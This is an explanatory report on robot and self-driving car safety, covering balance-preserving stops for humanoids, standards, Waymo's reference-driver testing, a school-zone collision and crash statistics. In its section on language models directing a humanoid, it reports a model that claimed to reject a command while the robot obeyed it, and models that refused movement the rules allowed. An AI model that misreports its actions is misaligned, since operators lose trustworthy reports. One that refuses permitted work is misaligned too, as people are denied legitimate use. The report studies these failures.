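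Simpler sensing is easier to certify. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its fenceless arm, which can move at up to 10 m/s, had received certification with all its safety functions at level d. The arm detects nearby objects by measuring their distance. A safety function based on distance can slow the arm for anything nearby, without first recognising it as a person.

### When stopping is dangerous

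Cutting power is the most reliable way to stop a robot arm, but it makes a walking robot fall. Ding and colleagues at Siemens call this the fail-passive gap, because safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless. A humanoid has to stop under power and then stay balanced, so its sensors, computer and motors must keep working.

How quickly a walking robot can stop depends on where it is in its step. With both feet on the ground, it can slow down quickly. With one foot in the air, it usually has to finish the step first. In a simple model with the centre of mass 1 m above the ground, a robot moving at 1 m/s has to put its foot about 0.32 m ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest. If it froze in mid-step, it would topple forward, so stopping too hard can itself cause an accident.

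Ding and colleagues built a 3 by 1.5 m work cell, with a light curtain on its open side, for a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid robot. The table gives the longest time for each stage.

| Stage | Longest time |
| --- | --- |
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms |
| Input module | 10 ms |
| Safety controller | 40 ms |
| Wireless message | 39 ms |
| Robot receives the message | 20 ms |
| Robot comes to a balanced stop | 1,000 ms |

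The total is about 1.1 s, during which a person walks about 1.8 m. This distance is longer than one side of the cell, even before adding the robot's movement or the allowance for reaching. The total is calculated for a wireless link that is working normally. The robot waits up to 192 ms for a message before it treats the connection as lost, and counting that wait instead of the normal link delay would raise the total to 1.27 s and the walking distance to 2.0 m.

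In 12 tests, Ding and colleagues cut the connection in four ways, and the robot reached a balanced stop within 1.3 s every time. This is encouraging, but 12 tests are too few to rule out frequent failures. Engineers can use established methods to assign a performance level to the external sensors and safety controller, but not yet to the balancing software, because nobody has determined how often it fails.

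Some robots will fall anyway, so manufacturers also try to make falls less harmful. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes Neura Robotics' 80 kg humanoid, which tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 m, the fall releases about 630 J, roughly 400 times the energy in the chest example. Only part of that energy would reach a person nearby, but a fall can still exceed any limit meant for gentle contact. Dexmate avoids the problem with a wheeled base that holds the heavy battery and electronics near the floor.

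Manufacturers told the same outlet in July 2026 that they knew of no humanoid that had seriously hurt or killed anyone. This is weak evidence of safety, since few humanoids work beside people. Agility's robots at a car-parts factory, for example, work inside a plexiglass cage.

A drone has even fewer options, because it falls if its motors stop. If it falls from 20 m, it hits the ground after about 2 s at 71 km/h. It may still be able to hover or land after a fault, and a drone with six or eight motors can often keep flying after losing one. A parachute can help after a total power failure, but only if the drone is high enough for it to open.

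### A standard for robots that have to balance

No published ISO standard covers industrial robots that need power to stay upright. According to the ISO proposal for one, the standard for driverless trucks excludes these robots, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of robots moving around, and the service-robot standard doesn't cover industrial sites.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft in June 2026. According to ISO, it covers legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover flying robots or household humanoids. A second part will deal with installing the robots for particular jobs.

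ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the ISO safety standard for humanoids and aimed to publish it around May 2028. Until then, a factory can certify the light curtain around a humanoid, but there is no dedicated international standard for certifying that the robot can stop without losing its balance.

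### Fast balance and slow plans

Humanoids keep balance separate from slower decisions about what to do. China's first six national standards for humanoids, which take effect on 1 April 2027, put numbers on the fast layers. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), an interview in the Beijing Daily, lists them:

- Each joint's controller should run at least once every 1 ms.
- The robot must update its measurements of its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second.
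- It must recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 ms.

The standards also advise a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people.

In the simple balance model, an uncorrected lean grows by about 6% in 20 ms and about 50-fold in 1.26 s. A slow program therefore can't keep the robot upright while the robot carries a box, though the program can choose which box to fetch. If the slow program stops responding, the balance controller can keep the robot standing.

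### Language models directing humanoids

*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested whether language models could also follow safety rules while directing a humanoid. The models received spoken-style commands as text, checked simulated sensors and called functions such as "walk forward". Their five safety rules included limiting speed to 30% when a person was within 1 m and stopping when a person was within 0.5 m. The table shows results from five 100-command sessions for each model, with the full conversation kept in memory.

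| Model | Median response | 95% of responses within | Rule violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| qwen3:8b, on a local computer | 1.26 s | 1.66 s | 156 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 s | 13.0 s | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 s | 9.9 s | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 s | 8.5 s | 0 |

One rule required movement to stop when the camera disconnected, and the test allowed 500 ms for this. The three cloud models were an order of magnitude too slow. The local model took 1.26 s, about 2.5 times the limit, so Bajrami and colleagues overstate the delay when they describe even the fastest model as an order of magnitude too slow. The local model was still far too slow, because a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2 m in that time.

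Some mistakes were unrelated to response time. With a person 0.6 m away, GPT-4o-mini replied that it had rejected a command to move at 50% speed, but the robot moved at 50% anyway. In an early run, Gemini called the stop function hundreds of times without finishing its answer. The models often refused to move the robot even when the rules allowed slow movement, which is safe but makes the robot less useful.

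These models are small, and stronger ones would probably break fewer rules. The delay may be harder to remove, since even GPT-6 Astra needed several seconds per command when it drove a real car. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that simple monitors on the robot should enforce urgent limits, while language models should handle slower judgments that are hard to write as a formula, such as not handing someone a tool blade-first.

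The monitor also needs the right distance limit. The benchmark was designed for the Unitree G1, the robot that can take about 1.1 s to stop in the Siemens cell. If someone is walking towards the robot, a monitor that waits until they are 0.5 m away should have acted when they were more than a metre farther away, however quickly it responds.

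## Testing against a model of a careful human driver

Even a car with a good planner, a monitor and working backups will hit a pedestrian who steps out too close in front of it. To judge whether the car responded well, engineers often compare it with a reference driver, a model of how an attentive human would have responded in the same situation.

### Choosing the conflicts

If a child runs into a test car's path once in a million miles, a company needs 100 million miles to collect 100 cases, and by then its engineers will have changed the software many times. In scenario-based testing, they choose the conflicts instead:

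1. They collect situations in which a crash is possible but avoidable.
2. They recreate each one in simulation or on a test track.
3. They run the driving system through it, then the reference driver.
4. They compare how often each one collides and how badly it would injure people.

*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo tested its system against a model of a careful human driver before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests cover only conflicts that someone else starts, for example by running a red light. Waymo tests failures of the car's own parts separately.

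Police crash records cover the whole country but contain little about the last seconds before impact and miss many minor crashes. Naturalistic driving studies, which record volunteers' everyday driving with cameras and sensors, capture those seconds and include near misses. To fill the remaining gaps, Waymo's engineers generate cases by combining road layouts, road users and manoeuvres, then discard combinations that can't lead to a conflict.

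Expanding a self-driving service to a new city requires new test cases. Waymo's cars encountered eight to nine times as many pedestrians in San Francisco and central Phoenix as in the suburbs where the service already ran, so its engineers added cases in which a pedestrian breaks out of a crowd, a scooter rider suddenly leaves a crosswalk, and a person jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

Waymo then compared the library with 419 simulated conflicts from test drives in which the safety driver had taken over. Although the library was built on years of driving, it had no counterpart for 106 of the conflicts, or 25%. Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways. Waymo added the missing cases to the library.

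The scenarios also need the right difficulty, because a conflict that every driver avoids, or that no driver avoids, can't separate good drivers from bad ones. Waymo's engineers therefore vary the reference driver's response time and check that its collision rate changes by more than chance would explain. If it doesn't, they add scenarios. A program that searches for failures, like the one Corso and colleagues trained, can find more unusual cases, but the scenarios it produces change with the software being tested, which makes it hard to compare releases.

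Waymo doesn't weight the scenarios by how often they occur on the road, so a car that avoids 90% of the collisions in the library might avoid far more or far fewer than 90% in traffic.

### From the simulator to the street

Most of Waymo's simulations start from sensor recordings made on a test track, where drivers act out a conflict at a safe distance. Engineers then change the other road users' positions or speeds to make the conflict urgent. They generate the sensor data entirely by computer when a scene is too dangerous or impractical to stage.

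A simulated car that computed instantly would brake earlier than the real car would. Kusano and colleagues therefore assume that each program in the simulation takes its 95th-percentile running time from real driving. The slowest 5% of cycles, often in crowded scenes, take longer than the simulation assumes.

To check the simulator, staff repeat about 70 scenarios on the track with soft dummies and don't intervene even if the car is about to hit one. The simulator has to produce at least as many collisions as the track does. In most runs, the simulated car must also be at least as far along as the real one at the same moment, meaning it doesn't slow down sooner.

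Kusano and colleagues conclude that the simulator tends to produce too many collisions. But the first check compares totals, so a collision missing from the simulation can be offset by one that happens only in the simulation. The dummies also represent only pedestrians and cyclists, while just over half of the scenarios involve a conflict with a vehicle.

### When the clock starts

Response time is often hard to measure in traffic because there is no clear moment to start the clock, as there is when a light turns red in a laboratory test. For example, a car in a side road may creep forward, pause and then pull out. If the clock starts at the first creep, a driver who sensibly waited looks slow. Starting it when the car enters the lane gives a negative response time to a driver who anticipated the move and responded earlier.

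In 2022, Waymo's researchers proposed measuring response time from the onset of surprise, when evidence first contradicts what the driver expected. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström, 2023) uses a neural network to predict where a road user will be, then compares the prediction with what happened. One of its measures is surprisal, −log P, where P is the probability the network gave to the outcome. With natural logarithms, a movement predicted at 50% scores 0.7 and one predicted at 1% scores 4.6.

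They demonstrated four measures on two recorded events, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a right turn. With one measure, surprise began earlier when the software compared the event with an older prediction. The moment the clock starts therefore still depends partly on a setting the analyst chooses.

The response time in Waymo's model is a straight line:

T = a + br

where r is the ramp-up time, from the first surprising evidence to the end of the surprising event, and a and b are constants fitted to human drivers who had their eyes on the road. Kusano and colleagues don't give the constants, so the table uses a = 0.5 s and b = 0.75 as an illustration.

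| Event | Ramp-up time | Response time | Distance at 50 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Child runs out between parked cars | 0.2 s | 0.65 s | 9 m |
| Car pulls out of a side road | 1.0 s | 1.25 s | 17 m |
| Car drifts slowly across the lane | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 28 m |

A slow drift gives the driver more time to react but also more reason to doubt that anything is wrong. Lowering the parameter *a* makes the reference driver react faster in every event. Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, so its cars have to match a faster reference driver in those conflicts.

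### A driver who never looks away

Waymo's 2022 reference driver model, NIEON, is named for a non-impaired driver with eyes always on the conflict. No one drives this way all the time, because everyone sometimes looks at a mirror or the dashboard. In each scenario, Waymo runs the model braking, swerving left and swerving right. It then counts whichever response had the best outcome, while a real driver has to choose one without knowing the result.

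NIEON is a demanding standard for reactions. In simulations of real fatal crashes, replacing the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake with NIEON removed 84% of the serious-injury risk. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2022) found that Waymo's system had a lower serious-injury risk than NIEON in every simulated event. Waymo reported in 2022 that its system avoided 75% of the collisions and removed 93% of the risk, while NIEON avoided 62.5% of the collisions. These simulations used computer-generated sensor data, so they were a weaker test of whether the car would recognise the hazard.

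The larger study by Kusano and colleagues used more than 13,000 scenarios, sorted into 35 groups by type of conflict. In each group, Waymo's system had to do at least as well as NIEON at avoiding both collisions and serious-injury events. A collision counted as a serious-injury event if the predicted probability of serious injury reached 5% for a crash between vehicles, 10% for an adult pedestrian or a cyclist, or 1.5% for a child. The system passed, but Kusano and colleagues don't report by how much.

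NIEON isn't an independent standard for judging a tested car's approach, because its response depends on that approach. In one comparison, a new software release collided with crossing pedestrians more often than the previous one, because it braked early where the old release had braked lightly and passed close by. The change also altered when NIEON began its evasive manoeuvre, so the gap between the software and NIEON grew by only one collision. Waymo kept the more cautious behaviour.

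### A driver model that changes its plan

NIEON commits to one manoeuvre, but people adjust as a conflict unfolds. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that also adjusts. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to keep what it observes close to what it expects and prefers. The modelled driver prefers to keep its speed, stay in its lane, use the controls gently and avoid collisions. It also assumes that others will follow the rules until they visibly break them.

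In one simulation, the model followed another car at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 1.5 s behind, when that car braked hard:

1. For 0.6 s, the model didn't notice the braking, because the car ahead was growing too slowly in its view.
2. For another 0.6 s, surprise built up until it reached the threshold for making a new plan.
3. Moving the foot from one pedal to the other took 0.2 s.

The car began to slow 1.4 s after the one ahead. Without the second stage, the model responded much faster than people do.

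Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two kinds of conflict, then tested it on a third, in which a car turned right into the driver's path at a junction. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 s of those measured for people in a driving simulator.

The model also reproduced human failures. In another simulator experiment, most people crashed when an oncoming car steered directly at them, apparently because they couldn't tell which way it would go. The model crashed in 82% of its runs, and in 52% when it could consider ten times as many plans. Reproducing these crashes makes the model a better description of people, but an 82% crash rate is a low standard for a machine. Engineers who use such a model still have to decide whether the car should match a typical human driver or the best one imaginable.

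In June 2026, Waymo (2026) named the model ReD, for Reference Driver, and said it uses ReD to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. Waymo hopes the rest of the industry will move towards a shared approach, according to Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*. The model needs testing on pedestrians before other companies adopt it. All three kinds of conflict involved a single other vehicle, and Schumann and colleagues note that the model's vision would need additions to represent a pedestrian stepping into the road from the side.

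### Two readings of "competent and careful"

The basic reference driver in UN Regulation 157, the level 3 lane-keeping rule, is much simpler. Once a car cutting in has moved 0.375 m from the centre of its lane, the reference driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk and 0.75 s more to start braking, then reaches full braking of 0.774 g in another 0.6 s. From 60 km/h, this driver stops in about 42 m. The automated system must avoid any collision that the reference driver would have avoided.

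Anyone can check that calculation, and the same model driver applies to every manufacturer. NIEON covers many more situations, but Waymo chose its settings. The UN model's weakness is that it only brakes, and it takes 1.15 s to start braking however quickly the other car moves across.

The regulation describes this model as a competent and careful human driver. British criminal law has long used the same phrase more broadly. A person drives dangerously if their driving falls far below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, so someone with excellent reflexes can still be guilty of dangerous driving for going too fast past a school.

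The newer UN rules for automated driving also refer to a competent and careful human driver. A British proposal from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the phrase, allowing for national differences. Manufacturers could use a reference driver or a behaviour-based approach.

Testing a vehicle against a reference driver gives a clear result for a particular conflict. Behavioural requirements, such as slowing where parked vehicles block the view, can also apply when no conflict follows, so an inspector can identify careless driving before it causes a collision. But someone has to write those requirements for each kind of street, and it is harder to agree on how slow is slow enough than on a response time.

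### The collision in Santa Monica

The two readings raise different questions about the Santa Monica collision of 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 8:30 a.m., a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school, turned left onto 24th Street and drove north with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead.

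The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) on a dry road in daylight. It braked but hit her near its right headlight, when she had almost crossed its path from the left. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the far kerb. The Los Angeles Times reported that fire department staff evaluated and released her.

The speed limit was 25 mph, and the car had left a 15 mph zone about 40 feet (12 m) earlier. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. NHTSA also described the SUV that hid the girl as double-parked, but the NTSB's later account, which places the SUV in the queue, is probably more reliable because it draws on video.

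Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the company's car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. Waymo estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, with more than five times the energy of the car's impact at under 6 mph. If both braked at 8 m/s², the human would have started braking about 0.26 s after the car did. That delay is believable, but outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Waymo doesn't give the modelled human's response time or braking.

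### What a careful driver would have done earlier

Koopman, in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, objects that the comparison starts too late. A child appearing between vehicles is an ordinary event at school drop-off time, and a careful driver would have allowed for it before she came into view. NIEON measures only what happens afterwards. Koopman also told Axios (*Robot vs. human*, 2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

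Waymo's own figures support the objection. If the car had been travelling below about 16 mph and had braked equally hard from the same point, it would have stopped before reaching the girl, because √(17² − 6²) = 15.9. The table extends the calculation to other speeds, assuming braking at 8 m/s² after a delay of 0.47 s for the car (the earlier estimate for a typical system) and 0.73 s for the human.

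| Speed beforehand | Waymo car's impact speed | Attentive human's impact speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
| 17 mph | under 6 mph (Waymo) | 14 mph (Waymo's model) |
| 25 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph |

A human driving at 13 mph would therefore have avoided her despite slower reactions, while the Waymo car, driving at 17 mph, hit her. The calculation treats the girl as already standing at the point of impact, but she was running, so a slower car would also have given her more time to get clear.

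The bottom row shows the problem with using the reference driver alone. A car driving at the speed limit would have hit the girl at 22 mph, which could have killed her, yet it would still have done better than an attentive human who approached at the same speed.

In Waymo's favour, its car was already 8 mph below the limit, but it had just turned a corner, and nobody outside the company knows whether it was driving slowly as a precaution or still accelerating. Driving at 13 mph past stopped vehicles beside a school at 8:30 on a Friday adds a few seconds to a trip, although doing so past every line of stopped vehicles would make the service very slow. Waymo has a good case that its car reacted faster than a person would have, but that doesn't show whether the car approached carefully enough. A fairer test would let the reference driver set its own speed from the corner onwards.

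NHTSA opened its investigation on 28 January to determine whether the car used appropriate caution as it approached, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also plans to examine how Waymo's system is meant to behave around schools, whether the system keeps to speed limits there, and what the car did after the impact.

The NTSB published its preliminary account on 3 March without naming a probable cause, and a week later Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reported that the agency was still investigating. Neither agency appears to have published a finding by early December 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported on 9 November on an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, but that is the separate inquiry about school buses.

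## What the road record shows and how many miles it takes

Comparing a car with a reference driver can show how well it handles conflicts that engineers have chosen. Finding out whether a driverless fleet hurts fewer people than human drivers do requires counting its crashes per mile driven. Minor crashes are common enough to give a reliable rate quickly, but deaths are so rare that a fleet may have to drive hundreds of millions of miles before its death rate is reliable.

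### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. Its true death rate may still be well above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the rate is r deaths per mile and stays constant, the chance of no deaths in n miles is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

A common standard is to rule out any rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, so the highest rate that remains plausible is about

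r = 3/n

Under the rule of three, 3 million miles without a death would give us 95% confidence that the death rate is below one per million miles.

*Driving to Safety* (2016), a study by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. US road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million, the number of miles a fleet would have to drive without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

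One death raises the required distance to 435 million miles, because the highest plausible death rate after n miles is then 4.74/n instead of 3/n. More precise claims also require more miles, as Kalra and Paddock's results show.

| What the fleet has to show with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its rate is no higher than the human rate, if there have been no events | 275 million | 3.9 million |
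| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Its rate is below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The second row requires many miles because the relative uncertainty of a count shrinks only with the square root of the count. Measuring a death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence takes (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. The mileage in the third row leaves a 20% chance of failing to detect a real improvement.

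Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove their cars safe by test driving alone before release. That still holds for deaths in any new fleet, but a few million miles can be enough to reveal a large difference in injuries.

### Why testing can't establish extreme reliability

Aircraft engineers reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a flight computer allowed to fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ on a 10-hour flight, or about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for one failure if they tested a single unit, and 114 years if they tested 10,000.

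Human drivers' safety record is a far easier standard to test against than Mobileye's target of one death per billion hours. Human drivers' rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is one death in about 3.7 million hours at an average of 25 mph. To demonstrate that it meets Mobileye's target, a fleet would need to drive about 75 billion miles without a death.

Butler and Finelli used data from six programs to examine whether engineers could save time by extrapolating from how quickly software improves as they fix faults. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last fault that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing.

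The reason is that common faults show up early and leave the rare ones behind. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also work out what a clean record implies for someone with no other information about a system. The chance that it survives a further time t after running for t₀ without failure is

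t₀/(t₀ + t)

A car that has driven a million miles without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of driving another million without one, and a 9% chance of driving another 10 million.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject the common reading that they set one fixed limit for all software. Cheap computing has since made very long simulated tests feasible, but the main doubts are then whether the simulator is realistic and whether the test can detect a wrong answer.

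### What other evidence can add

Bayesian methods combine what a car company already knows about its car with the road record. They start from a prior belief and update it as the miles accumulate. Analysts can choose a prior because it is convenient and not notice that it is optimistic.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this by asking for only a small part of the prior and assuming the worst about the rest. Suppose engineers are 90% confident before road testing that their car is 100 times safer than human drivers, perhaps because they have verified a simple backup braking system. The calculation then goes as follows:

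1. It puts the other 10% on a car that only just fails to match human drivers, because clean miles have the most trouble ruling that out.
2. The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1. They have to reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence.
3. The clean record therefore has to be about 2.1 times as likely with the good car as with the bad one, which takes 69 million miles.

That is a quarter of RAND's figure. But if the engineers start out only 10% confident, they need 476 million miles. A death also raises the required mileage much more under this method, because a nearly perfect car would almost never cause one. With 90% initial confidence and one death, they need about 1.6 billion miles.

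Prior evidence can therefore replace a lot of driving, but only if it is good. A regulator who accepts 69 million miles instead of 275 million is relying on the 90% figure and should ask where it came from.

### New software and new cities

All of these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Jones (2025), in the mailing-list post *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a comment on RAND's study in which Strigini stresses this assumption. A robotaxi company violates the assumption whenever it updates its software or starts service in another city.

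Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of the old version's record still counts for the new version. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the engineers are 99% confident that the new version is no worse, they still need about 19 million miles without a death from the new version. If they are only 80% confident, they need about 170 million. The same figures apply to moving an unchanged car to a new city.

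The old miles can't remove the remaining doubt about the update because the old version drove them. In the worst case, the old version was excellent and the update broke something. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. Engineers can reduce the doubt by testing what changed, for instance by running both versions through the same simulated conflicts.

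The new version needs 170 million miles, more than the 69 million for a car with no history, because the engineers have made a weaker claim about it. The 69 million depended on 90% confidence that the car had reached its target. For the new version, the engineers have claimed only that it is probably no worse than the old one. If they can directly justify 90% confidence that the new version has reached the target, they should use that claim instead.

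### Waymo's first 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human driver in the vehicle. Its Safety Impact page compares the crashes on those miles with a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. The last column below is calculated from the published differences.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Waymo crashes |
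| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | about 3 |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | about 80 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | about 183 |

The count includes crashes that other drivers caused. It also includes injuries to anyone involved, such as pedestrians and people in other cars.

Chance matters most in the first row, where Waymo's vehicles had three serious crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. The standard 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%. The count may rise, because Waymo lists a crash's status as unknown if it can't obtain the police report in time. Three more serious crashes would lower the reduction to about 90%.

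Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions, since splitting them by version would leave too few crashes in each group. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insuring fleets that enter new conditions, gives a total of 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025. About a third of the miles therefore date from the first half of 2026, so the average is weighted towards recent software.

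A short-lived fault could still barely change that average. At about 3.9 million miles a week, an update that tripled the injury rate for one week would add about five crashes and raise the overall rate from 0.67 to 0.69. Waymo's engineers would probably notice the extra crashes, but a reader of the published total would not.

### How the human benchmark works

Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Because crash rates tend to be higher in dense districts, the researchers give more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most.

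A fleet's own record counts each of its crashed cars, so the human rate it is compared with has to count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with human crashes per mile makes Waymo look almost twice as bad as it is.

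Waymo also adjusts the injury benchmark for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. The adjustment divides the police-reported figure by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The comparisons for serious injuries and airbag deployments don't use this adjustment.

A single national adjustment may be wrong for a particular city, and the benchmark varies widely between cities. The table shows Waymo's injury results beside those of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which compared all crashes police would normally record.

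| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference according to Waymo | Difference according to IIHS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +4% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | – |

Waymo's crash rate hardly changes from city to city, so most of the variation in its results comes from differences in human drivers' crash rates. In San Francisco, Waymo reports one of its largest reductions and IIHS reports one of its smallest. The studies cover different years and kinds of crash. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) also suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the small IIHS gap. Until someone reconciles the two figures, Waymo's 90% reduction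 for San Francisco deserves less trust than its overall result.

### An outside count and insurance claims

The IIHS study matters because Waymo didn't run it. Researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that about 22% were serious enough for a police report. Of those more serious crashes, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars, over almost 50 million miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers had 900,509 police-reported crashes over about 222 billion miles. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to the company's own figure.

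Austin's result means almost nothing. Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, over which the average human rate predicts about two crashes.

The overall figure depends on how the researchers judged each description. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to apply a similar standard and classed about 27% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, the reduction would be about 60%. The human figure leaves out crashes that drivers should have reported but didn't, which is probably a larger error in the other direction. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage go unreported.

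Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers from the same postcodes. Over the first 3.8 million miles, property-damage claims were 76% less frequent, and there were no bodily-injury claims. Over 25.3 million miles, property-damage claims were 88% less frequent and bodily-injury claims were 92% less frequent.

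Claims also partly reflect responsibility, because people claim against the driver they think is at fault. A car that others often hit from behind can have few claims against it while still being in many crashes. The larger study also made a stricter comparison, with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment. The reductions were still 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage doesn't come mainly from driving newer cars.

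### Which crashes remain

Waymo's advantage differs by type of crash. These are injury crashes through June 2026.

| Type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
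| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In most of them, the Waymo car is probably the one in front. According to IIHS, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

Jang found the same imbalance without using mileage. In fairly serious front-to-rear crashes, driverless cars from all companies struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were struck. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. If driverless cars are hit more often because they brake abruptly, this comparison makes them look better than they are. Jang saw no sign of that in how often the cars were stationary when hit, but that isn't direct evidence about braking.

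A self-driving car can't control how closely others follow it, but it can brake earlier and more gently. Unnecessary hard stops are errors by the driving system, even when the driver behind is legally at fault for the crash.

Earlier data showed the same pattern. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues, covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025. It also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections (confidence interval 87% to 99%), and none of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers. At 7.1 million miles, the overall reduction in injury crashes had been 80%. The estimate has barely changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, so early luck is an unlikely explanation.

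### What the record says about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes because it considers its mileage too small for a significant result. At the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would have a 5.2% chance of causing none, so even a record with no deaths would narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With one death, the fleet's true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.75 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate.

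The national rate is also only a rough guide because it includes rural roads and freeways, and because it counts people killed, whereas Waymo counts how many of its vehicles were in crashes of each severity. A proper comparison would use the rate at which vehicles on the same city streets are in fatal crashes.

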